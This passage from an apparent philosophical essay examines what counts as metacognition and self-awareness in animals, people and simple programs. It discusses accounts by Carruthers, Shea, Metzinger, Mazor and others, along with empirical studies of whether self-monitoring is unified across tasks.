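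They are more open to model-free metacognition in animals. They reject two possible examples of it but defend two others. One is a signal with the content "unknown", which they find in curiosity, interest and failed memory searches. The other is a signal of mental effort. Carruthers has separately criticised some of Shea's proposals for metarepresentation without concepts, the best known of which is the reward prediction error.

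This grants animals more than Carruthers and Williams did in 2019, when they explained curiosity as a question about the world and saw no reason to think that animals represent their own cognition. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) traces the change from Carruthers's 2018 account, a "stark denial" that curious animals represent knowledge or its absence. Carruthers now thinks that two signals, with the contents "not known" and "learning is happening", produce and sustain animals' curiosity.

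The second signal explains how animals learn to investigate. Hungry rats that find fresh bedding in their cage explore it before they eat the food in plain view. For exploring to become a habit, something has to reward it, and here the reward can't be food. A rat that finds shredded paper learns what is in the bedding, but learning this can't reward the rat unless something in the rat registers that it has learned.

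*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* gives speed as a reason for the first signal. Many models of recognition assume that brain activity builds up for each possible answer until the activity for one reaches a threshold. If curiosity began when no answer reached the threshold, the brain would not need to represent ignorance, but it would have to wait for some time limit before concluding that recognition had failed. Curiosity often starts almost at once, and a separate signal that competes with the answers would be faster than waiting.

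Carruthers's example is a cat that sees a new mechanical toy. Suppose the threshold is 10 and that, at each step, "not known" gains 4 minus the gain of the strongest answer. A real mouse adds 3.5 to "mouse" at each step, so "mouse" reaches the threshold in three steps, when "not known" has 1.5. The toy adds 1 to "mouse" and 1.5 to "ball", so "not known" gains 2.5 and reaches the threshold in four steps, whereas "ball" would have needed seven. The cat then approaches cautiously and pats the toy.

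*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* follows Carruthers in calling this signal "innocently" metacognitive. The signal plays only one role, represents ignorance without classifying it as ignorance, and need not contribute to self-awareness. It could occur in very simple creatures, perhaps including bees, which make exploratory flights around the hive before they start foraging. The paper acknowledges that no known data show that insect curiosity works as it does in mammals.

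Nagel's discussion raises doubt about whether the signal is about knowledge. If the cat mistakes the toy for a mouse, its hesitation ends, although it still doesn't know what the toy is. The signal can therefore be read as "undecided" at least as well as "not known". Nagel notes that Carruthers wavers over whether curiosity aims at knowledge or only at belief. Nagel also points out that curiosity can grow without any failure of recognition. Someone who has promised not to open an envelope may get more curious about its contents each day, though the envelope looks the same.

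It is harder to dispute what the signal of mental effort is about. Carruthers and Williams propose that it rises and falls with how heavily the animal is using its capacities for attention and control, and that the animal takes this effort into account when deciding whether to concentrate. Suppose an easy task earns two pellets and a demanding one earns three. If the effort is as unpleasant as losing half a pellet, the demanding task is worth 2.5 pellets and the animal should choose it. If the effort is as unpleasant as losing 1.5 pellets, the animal should choose the easy task.

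A laptop does something similar when it measures how busy its processor is and postpones a backup until the load falls. It measures its own processing and uses the result to control that processing, so on this account it is hard to deny that the laptop has some model-free metacognition. The "not known" signal is no harder to build, since the rule in the cat example takes one line. Carruthers and Williams could accept both results, because model-free metacognition is meant to be undemanding. But then finding it in an animal gives no reason to think the animal is self-aware.

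### Do the kinds deserve one name?

These two divisions don't match. For Shea and colleagues, a rat that opts out because of a signal in its own brain is using System 1 metacognition. For Carruthers and Williams, it is probably just estimating risk, although the same rat may have model-free metacognition when it explores its bedding. So researchers who agree that there are two kinds can still disagree about which animals have the undemanding kind, and why.

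It also leaves open whether the two kinds of metacognition share more than a name. Two different minerals are called jade, and a geologist who learns how one forms learns nothing about the other. The two kinds of metacognition would deserve a common name if researchers could regularly learn something about one by studying the other.

Shea and colleagues make a fairly good case for this. On their account, both kinds represent properties of cognitive processes and help to control them, and System 2 often uses information from System 1. For example, a large prediction error may make a task feel awkward, and a person can then learn what that feeling means. If they are right, changing the System 1 signal should change the confidence people report. Those reports should also track people's accuracy more closely when System 2 has direct access to such a signal than when it has to infer reliability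 from several weak clues.

The case for counting regulation without representation as a kind of metacognition is weaker. Carruthers argues that researchers have used one word for two concepts, executive control of any process and metarepresentation, and that they should study each separately as well as how the two are related. This would avoid some confusion, because a mechanism that responds to reliability as a thermostat responds to temperature may have nothing important in common with a thought about one's memory, except that both involve one process acting on another.

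Buckner, Shriver and colleagues (2009), in *How “weak” mindreaders inherited the earth*, question how useful it is to draw such lines. If their doubts about mindreading are right, what Carruthers posits as a single faculty of metarepresentation may be a new use of abilities that evolved for other purposes. An account of those abilities would then be more informative than a sharp division between having the faculty and lacking it.

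### Three measurements in place of one

The other version of the reply puts every system on a scale from slight metacognition to full self-awareness. Accuracy is a poor basis for this scale. After a short wait, the two-copy program is almost always right on the tests it accepts, which makes it far more accurate than most people's judgements of their own memory. It may be a more accurate monitor than a person, but hardly anyone would conclude that it is more self-aware.

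Fleming and colleagues provide a better starting point by distinguishing three dimensions. They call a behaviour second-order if it depends on another behaviour, as a bet on an answer does, and a representation meta-level if it is about the subject's own cognition. The third dimension is conscious access. A second-order behaviour doesn't need a meta-level representation, because someone could bet on her answer about a picture just by considering how clear the picture was.

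The table places several cases on these dimensions. The error-driven learner is the two-line program that corrects its own predictions of reward.

| Case | Order of behaviour | Level of representation | Conscious access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-driven learner | first | meta, if Shea is right | no |
| Monkey that skips a hard visual trial | first | unclear | unclear |
| Monkey that bets after answering | second | unclear | unclear |
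| Typist who slows after an unnoticed error | second | probably meta | no |
| Adult who says she has forgotten a name | second | meta | yes |

Fleming and colleagues count skipping a hard visual trial as first-order because it is another response to the display. Hampton's monkeys are harder to classify because they decided whether to take a memory test before they saw the answers, so their choice arguably depended on a response they had not yet made.

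The adult ranks highest, but the rest don't fall on a single scale. If the betting monkey relies only on the strength of the evidence for its answer, it ranks above the error-driven learner in behaviour and below it in representation. Which of them has more metacognition depends on how much weight each dimension gets, and the map doesn't determine the weights.

Evidence from patients is mixed on whether metacognition has levels, with the highest concerning the self and being the easiest to lose. In one experiment that Fleming and colleagues describe, people with schizophrenia judged their own performance normally but made unusual judgements about whether they were in control of what happened, which fits this view. But in studies of patients with dementia, brain injuries or schizophrenia, insight into one aspect of an illness didn't necessarily predict insight into another, which suggests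 that a person's overall level of self-awareness would be a poor guide to what she knows about herself.

### Difficulty as a part of self-knowledge

Langland-Hassan gives a different reason to place animals partway to self-awareness. Under his rule, people infer from a question's difficulty that they don't know the answer. If people do use this rule, a monkey that detects difficulty has a component of full self-knowledge, even if it thinks only about the task. The rule works only if a person judges difficulty by trying the question, because a question that most people find hard may be easy for that person.

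The proposal can explain some mistakes. The young children who wrongly said they knew which of two objects was in a box may have found the question easy. If so, a child following the rule would have had no reason to deny that she knew.

But the rule can't explain every case. Someone who has Elton John's real name on the tip of her tongue finds the question very hard but still feels sure she knows the answer. She must be using another clue, perhaps a partial memory of the name, to tell a temporary failure from ignorance.

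Proust considers self-knowledge based on such rules shallow and merely verbal. Langland-Hassan asks whether self-awareness gets much deeper. Proust credits analytic metacognition with new abilities, such as resisting an impulse or rejecting what conflicts with one's values. Langland-Hassan replies that a strong competing desire could stop an impulse without any thought about one's own mind. He knows of no experiment that tests analytic metacognition without words, so it is hard to say what analytic metacognition adds.

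The proposal also predicts that if a sense of difficulty feeds into explicit judgements of confidence, people who opt out well should tend to judge their confidence well. Carruthers and Williams use this reasoning against the metacognitive reading of opting out. Nicholson and colleagues found a weak correlation between the two, which counts against Langland-Hassan too, though not decisively.

Even if the prediction succeeds, having a component of an ability isn't the same as having a little of the ability. Telling letters apart is an essential part of reading, but a pigeon that can tell A from B can't read even a little. The monkey may likewise have something that self-knowledge requires without having any self-knowledge.

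### Where does self-awareness begin?

Even a satisfactory scale would not settle the original dispute, because people could still disagree about where on it self-awareness begins. The error-driven learner and the noise-classifying program would probably be near the bottom and adults near the top. If self-awareness begins at the bottom, the program is slightly self-aware. If it begins higher up, someone has to say how high, and whether infants and rats are above or below that point.

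A defender can reply that many useful distinctions have vague boundaries. Day turns into night gradually, yet we can still tell noon from midnight. The lack of an exact boundary doesn't imply that the program and the adult are alike, or that something is wrong with the word "self-aware".

This is a good answer to anyone who demands a sharp line, but it is less helpful with rats and infants, because they aren't ordinary borderline cases. At dusk, two people can agree exactly how much light there is and differ only over whether to call it night. Proust and Carruthers would still disagree about what is happening inside the monkey even if they agreed precisely how to use "self-aware". Carruthers thinks the monkey's state concerns the risk of an action, while Proust thinks it evaluates the monkey's own perception.

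Vagueness is also more harmful when something important depends on the boundary. If self-awareness gave a creature a special claim against being confined or killed, people would have to decide how to treat creatures near the line. The law often handles vague boundaries by choosing a point, such as an eighteenth birthday. That works fairly well because everyone agrees how to measure age, and a mistake of a few months does limited harm. But people don't agree on how to measure self-awareness, and a misplaced line might exclude a whole species.

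Moral weight could instead rise gradually along the scale, so that small differences in self-awareness would make only small differences in how people should treat a creature. But if even the bottom of the scale has some weight, enough copies of a very simple system could together outweigh an animal. Suppose a rat has a weight of 1 and the noise-classifying program has a weight of 0.0001. A million copies of the program, which anyone could make in a few minutes, would together count for as much as 100 rats. Giving no weight to anything below a certain level would avoid this, but that level would be another boundary that needs a justification.

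It may be better to base moral standing less on metacognition. Bauer and Comstock argue that even a deflationary reading of the uncertainty experiments supports a higher moral standing for the animals, if we accept that they have psychological unity. If so, an animal could have that standing without thinking about its own thoughts. The capacity to suffer also seems to matter independently, since an infant's pain is bad whether or not she can tell that she has forgotten where her toy is. If moral standing depends mainly on such things, a vague boundary for self-awareness is much less of a problem, though whether rats are even close to that boundary is still disputed.

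## Requiring a unified self-model

An alternative to placing systems on a scale is to count an estimate of uncertainty as metacognition only if it is part of a single model that the system has of itself as a thinker. For example, someone who has slept badly expects to read slowly, forget names and miss things on the road. She doesn't have to discover each of these by making mistakes, because she knows that tiredness affects nearly everything she does. The requirement excludes the noise-classifying program, whose tally covers only one task, and the separate monitoring programs on one laptop.

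The requirement is stricter under some meanings of "unified" than others. The word could mean that one model serves many tasks, that the model persists over time, or that it links confidence to the system's body, memory and actions. A driver makes such a link when she trusts her reading of a road sign less because she left her glasses at home.

Persistence is easy to build, since a program only has to save its tallies to a file. It is also an odd requirement for people, since someone with severe amnesia can doubt her answer even if she forgets the doubt five minutes later. A self-model that serves many tasks is not much harder to build, because the program that times itself can use a single number for all of them. The links to body, memory and action seem closest to what defenders have in mind, because they would let a system work out why it is unsure.

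### A knowing self

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has described a self-model of this kind in detail, although he offers it as an account of the first-person perspective, not as a criterion for metacognition. *The myth of cognitive agency* (Metzinger, 2013) defines a phenomenal self-model as a conscious representation of the whole system, which may include its psychological and social properties as well as its body. An *epistemic agent model* is a special case that represents the system as something that knows, thinks or directs its attention, or at least could do so. Metzinger expresses the general case as "I am a self" and the special case as "I am a knowing self".

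A system can have an epistemic agent model without being able to reason. It is enough for the system to control its own attention and consciously represent itself as doing so. Metzinger's condition is therefore less demanding than one that requires concepts of mental states.

Metzinger (2015), in *M-Autonomy*, uses daydreaming to explain what the model contributes. Suppose someone drifts off during a meeting and starts planning her holiday. Her thoughts run on without her stopping them. According to Metzinger, she can still stop them but no longer consciously knows that she can. Once her epistemic agent model returns, she can end the daydream or choose to continue it. Metzinger uses the term "mental autonomy" for the condition in which a person can stop her current mental processes and knows that she can.

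One possible reason to require a self-model for metacognition is that a signal of uncertainty alone might make an animal decline a test just as an itch makes it scratch. If the animal also represents itself as uncertain, it could look again, give up on the question or dismiss the feeling.

However, Metzinger argues from research on mind-wandering and dreams that people lack mental autonomy for about two thirds of their conscious lives. Any self-monitoring they do during that time would not count as metacognition. The requirement would probably exclude the typist too, because she doesn't represent herself as having noticed her error.

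The end of a daydream is an even harder case. Metzinger thinks that in most cases an unconscious event has to restore the epistemic agent model, either by chance or through implicit knowledge of the ability to regain control. If implicit knowledge restores it, something is monitoring the person's thinking while the model is absent. It would be strange to deny that this monitoring is metacognition, since it gives her back control of her thoughts.

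The requirement doesn't clearly exclude machines either. Metzinger says that a machine could in principle have mental autonomy. A laptop's operating system keeps a single list of all running programs and their processor use, and it can suspend or stop almost any of them. It isn't conscious, and it doesn't represent the laptop as *knowing* anything. But if it fails because it isn't conscious, unity is irrelevant. If it fails because it doesn't represent the laptop as a knower, defenders must explain what such a representation requires beyond a variable labeled as the laptop's knowledge.

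### Would I have seen it?

*Metacognition as modal cognition* (O'Neill, Lagnado and Fleming, 2025) gives a more testable account of how a self-model is used. It proposes that people evaluate their own cognition by using a simplified model of it to answer "what if" questions. It distinguishes three kinds of question, based on computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, in which each level requires more knowledge of how a system works.

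In their example, a person has to say whether a faint stimulus is present. Let *S* be 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, with each equally likely. The person receives a signal

*X* = *S* + *ε*,

where *ε* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. She reports the stimulus whenever *X* is above zero.

Questions about *association* concern what one thing indicates about another. For example, if the stimulus is present, there is an 84 per cent chance that she reports it, and if her signal is −2.5, there is a 99 per cent chance that the stimulus is absent. An ordinary confidence rating answers this kind of question.

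Questions about *intervention* concern what would happen if someone changed part of the system. An experimenter who made the stimulus appear would get a report 84 per cent of the time, as before. But if the experimenter forced the signal to −2.5, perhaps by stimulating the brain, the signal would no longer be evidence about the stimulus, so the chance that the stimulus was absent would go back to 50 per cent.

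A *counterfactual* question is about how this particular occasion would have gone if something had been different. Suppose the signal was −2.5 and the person wonders whether she would have seen the stimulus if it had been there. The stimulus was almost certainly absent, which would make the noise −1.5. With the same noise, a stimulus would have produced a signal of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and she would have missed it. In the unlikely case that the stimulus was present, she did miss it. The answer is therefore no, even though she would detect 84 per cent of such stimuli in general.

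If her signal had been −0.8, she would have been only 83 per cent confident that the stimulus was absent. The noise would then probably have been 0.2, and a stimulus would have produced a signal of 1.2, so the chance that she would have seen it is also 83 per cent. She is more confident when she would have missed the stimulus than when she would probably have seen it, and nobody could guess this from her confidence ratings without a model of how she sees.

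The example also suggests that the counterfactual question isn't always the most useful one. A signal of −2.5 is excellent evidence that nothing was there, even though she would have missed the stimulus had it been there. Knowing how often one sees such things when they are there is usually more helpful for deciding whether seeing nothing means that nothing is there.

Mazor, in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that people need a self-model to judge that something is absent, because they must know that they would know if it were present. Suppose a cup is on a table half the time, and a person never sees a cup that isn't there. If she sees the cup 90 per cent of the time when it is there, then when she doesn't see it, there is still a 9 per cent chance that it is there. If boxes cover most of the table and she sees the cup only 20 per cent of the time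 when it is there, that chance rises to 44 per cent.

A sceptic can reply that she only needs to know that boxes hide cups, which is a fact about the world. This reply is less convincing when the difference comes from her own eyesight or attention. In *Beliefs about perception shape perceptual inference*, Mazor, Moran and Press report three experiments in which people tried to detect faint, partly hidden stimuli. They conclude that what people believe about their own perception affects what they decide they have seen.

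Adults can also simulate not knowing something. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they hadn't seen it. The pretenders needed about as many guesses as genuine players and reproduced the effect of uncertainty on how long people take to decide. Other people couldn't tell they were pretending, although their play showed statistical signs of overacting. Mazor and colleagues conclude that people have a rich but simplified model of their own cognition.

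It is less clear that people use the same model every time. *Self-Modelling in Inference about Absence* (2021), Mazor's doctoral thesis, finds that people rely on implicit knowledge of their own attention when they conclude that something is missing from a display. The thesis also examines how separate this inference is from metacognitive monitoring. If the two are largely separate, adults have at least two stores of self-knowledge.

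O'Neill and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis and don't claim that only minds can answer "what if" questions. Their own example makes it easy to write a program that answers the counterfactual one:

```
def would_have_seen(signal):
    total = 0
    for s in (-1, 1):
        noise = signal - s
        if 1 + noise > 0:
            total += chance(s, signal)
    return total
```

Here `chance` is the probability that the stimulus was present or absent, given the signal. The function returns 0 for a signal of −2.5 and about 0.83 for −0.8. The ability to answer such questions distinguishes a model from a bare confidence number, but a short program has it too, so it isn't enough to identify a mind.

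### Ten numbers about a camera

Even if the programmer did all the self-modelling in that example, other programs can learn about their own errors. *Learning a metacognition for object perception* (Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) describes MetaGen, which learns how often an object-recognition system misses each kind of object and how often it reports one that isn't there. MetaGen does this without access to the system's inner workings or feedback on which reports are correct.

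MetaGen does this by assuming that objects don't appear or disappear between views of the same scene. Suppose the system detects a cone and a cylinder in the first view, a cone, a cylinder and a sphere in the second, and only a cone in the third. The most likely explanation is that the scene contains a cone and a cylinder, and that the system missed the cylinder once and falsely detected the sphere. MetaGen adjusts its estimates of the system's error rates accordingly, then uses them to interpret later scenes.

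Suppose MetaGen has learned that the system misses a cylinder in 60 per cent of views and reports one that isn't there in 5 per cent. If the system now reports a cylinder in two of five views, that pattern is about 16 times as likely if the cylinder is there as if it is not (0.4² × 0.6³, compared with 0.05² × 0.95³). MetaGen should therefore accept the cylinder, although a majority vote would reject it.

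Berke and colleagues tested MetaGen on 35,000 simulated vision systems, each with 75 scenes. Its final accuracy about what was in the scenes was 85.6 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent for a majority vote and 80.7 per cent for a version of MetaGen that never updated its initial estimates of the error rates. The advantage was much greater with noisy systems. At one noise level, MetaGen was right 58.9 per cent of the time and the majority vote 19.2 per cent.

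For five shapes, MetaGen's model of the vision system consists of only ten numbers, a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each shape. Those numbers are enough to answer "would I have seen a cylinder if it had been there?" If the miss rate for cylinders is 60 per cent, the chance of seeing one at least once in five views is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent.

A defender could deny that this is a *self*-model, because MetaGen would learn the same ten numbers if someone connected it to another machine's camera, and nothing in those numbers marks the camera as its own. But a robot can find out which body is its own by sending commands to its motors and watching what moves, and roboticists have built machines that learn models of their own bodies in much this way.

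A designer could then connect the pieces by giving a robot one table of its own abilities. The table might list a 60 per cent chance of seeing a cup from across the room, an 80 per cent chance of remembering correctly which room the cup is in and a 90 per cent chance of gripping it. If these are independent, the robot's chance of fetching the cup is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 43 per cent. Its eyesight is the weakest ability in the table, so the robot drives closer. This raises its chance of seeing the cup to 95 per cent and its chance of fetching it to about 68 per cent.

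The robot's model serves several tasks, lasts over time and links perception, memory and action. Recognising real cups is hard, so the whole robot may not be simple. But a simulated robot in a world of five shapes would be simple, and its self-model would be just as unified.

### How unified are people?

If people had one system for monitoring all their thinking, someone who judged her memory well should also judge her eyesight well. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, tested this with 181 young adults, who recognised pairs of words, answered general-knowledge questions, judged which of two circles had more dots and did a working-memory task with letters and numbers. They rated their confidence after each of the 40 trials per task. The researchers scored how accurate these ratings were relative to each person's skill at the task.

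The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, and all but the lowest were clearly above zero, so the tasks shared between 7 and 48 per cent of the variation in metacognitive ability. A statistical model produced these figures by estimating everyone's scores together. When the researchers calculated each person's scores separately, only two correlations remained significant, at 0.21 and 0.25. They attribute the difference to the small number of trials. *Multidomain Metacognitive Task Assessment* reports a further problem, since a reanalysis of the same data found that many scores were close to the maximum.

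Later studies also find a modest overlap between tasks. Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, estimate that tasks share up to 15 to 20 per cent of the variation in metacognitive ability. The lowest correlation was between two very similar trivia tasks, one about nutrition and one about economics. Mazancieux, Hat and colleagues, in *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities*, analysed ten tasks in samples of 253 to 547 adults. They found that metacognitive ability generalised weakly across the tasks, with one module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive ones. The overlap may be larger for some pairs of tasks. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* reports a correlation of 0.58 between metacognitive ability in choices about lotteries and in choices between immediate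 and delayed rewards.

Brain damage and ageing can affect some kinds of metacognition and not others. Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory*, describe patients with damage to the front of the brain who were worse at judging their perception but not at judging their memory. Meunier-Duperray, Mazancieux and colleagues (2025), in *Does age affect metacognition?*, tested 443 adults and found that metacognition got worse with age for episodic memory, improved for general knowledge and stayed the same for visual perception.

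The 2023 review finds no evidence that a single mechanism monitors everything. According to the review, even the modest correlations could be misleading, because mood or attention can affect several separate monitors at once. If a unified self-model requires one mechanism for all tasks, adults probably don't have a unified self-model.

But a correlation between people is an imperfect measure of unity within a person. A single self-model could be accurate about someone's memory and poor about her eyesight, and her scores would then differ even though the model was unified. Comparisons within a person are more informative. The 2023 review describes an experiment in which people judged whether they were more likely to be right about something they had seen or something they had heard. They did this as precisely as when they compared two decisions within one sense, so confidence in sight and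 in hearing seems to use a common scale. Nobody has shown the same for perception and memory.

What people learn about themselves in one area may also not carry over to others. *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs* (2025), a study of 330 people, finds that general confidence is shared across areas but that people revise their beliefs about their own abilities one area at a time. Adults could still meet a looser requirement that the parts of the self-model be connected to some extent.

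### Infants, monkeys and mirrors

Children's self-monitoring seems to be less unified than adults'. *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring* describes research in which children aged eight and nine who monitored their arithmetic well also tended to monitor their spelling well (a correlation of 0.42), while younger children showed no such link. It would be absurd to conclude that metacognition begins at eight, so a defender of the unified self-model requirement can't demand consistency across subjects.

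Less is known about self-models in infants. Metzinger lists infancy, along with dementia and severe intoxication, among the conditions in which people don't experience themselves as controlling their attention. If he is right, and metacognition requires an epistemic agent model, infants don't have metacognition even if they ask for help finding a toy.

He is more generous to some animals, and thinks that many can control their attention and even direct it at themselves. His examples are chimpanzees, bottlenose dolphins and magpies that recognise themselves in mirrors. But a chimpanzee that uses a mirror to find a mark on its forehead has shown that it knows what its body looks like, and it might still have no idea how good its memory is. Rhesus monkeys usually fail mirror tests without training, yet they did well in Hampton's memory test.

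Evidence that monkeys' self-monitoring is unified is also mixed. Kornell and colleagues' monkeys transferred their betting from lines to pictures, but the 2023 review cites a more recent opt-out experiment that found domain-specific metacognition in non-human primates. A better test might be to make a monkey drowsy, let it discover that it is doing badly at one task, and see whether it immediately becomes more cautious at another. Even if it did, drowsiness might simply have weakened its tendency to answer in both tasks.

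### Can a small system be unified?

A defender of the requirement can accept that people's self-models are patchy but argue that unity comes in degrees. Adults would have a lot of it, monkeys and infants some, and MetaGen very little. Metzinger also says that the first-person perspective is graded.

Small systems are a problem for this requirement because they are often very unified. If unity is the proportion of a system's abilities that one model covers, the noise-classifying program gets a perfect score, because it has one ability and one tally that covers it. An adult with separate modules for perception and thought would score lower. If unity is instead the number of abilities that the model covers, adults score far higher than the program, but mainly because they can do more. This second measure is close to Shevlin's proposal to look for general intelligence, and the self-model adds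 little to it.

A better measure would count the pairs of abilities for which learning about one changes what the system expects of the other. The noise-classifying program and the separate programs on one laptop would score zero, and the robot that fetches cups would score at most three. Twenty abilities make 190 pairs, so a person with twenty would score about 48 even if only a quarter of the pairs were connected. A high score requires both a range of abilities and connections between them, and researchers could at least try to estimate it.

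Unfortunately, a programmer can get a high score cheaply. Suppose a program does twenty easy tasks, such as sorting numbers and matching colours, and contains this line:

```
confidence[task] = usual_accuracy[task] * alertness
```

If the program lowers `alertness` whenever it starts making more mistakes than usual, bad results in any task reduce its confidence in all the others. That one line of code connects all 190 pairs of tasks. A defender of the requirement could count only connections that reflect how the abilities actually depend on each other, but the program would meet this condition too if all twenty tasks ran on the same overheating processor.

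Treating unity as a matter of degree is therefore mostly another way of grading metacognition. It improves on a vague scale of self-awareness because it specifies what is being measured, but someone still has to decide how much unity is enough to count as metacognition.

The weakest plausible requirement is a model of one's own body. Metzinger accepts that people can have a minimal form of self-consciousness, based on identifying with a body, without an epistemic agent model. Infants who reach for toys would probably meet this requirement, since they seem to represent where their arms are. But so would a robot arm that calculates its own position. A body model is also the wrong kind of self-model for metacognition, because knowing how far one can reach doesn't involve knowing anything about one's thinking.

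A slightly stricter criterion would require the system to represent where it is directing its attention and that it could direct it elsewhere. Some infants might meet this criterion before they can recognise themselves in a mirror, though Metzinger would disagree if the representation had to be conscious. If it didn't, a robot with a swivelling camera could meet the criterion by storing the camera's current angle and the range of angles it can turn to.
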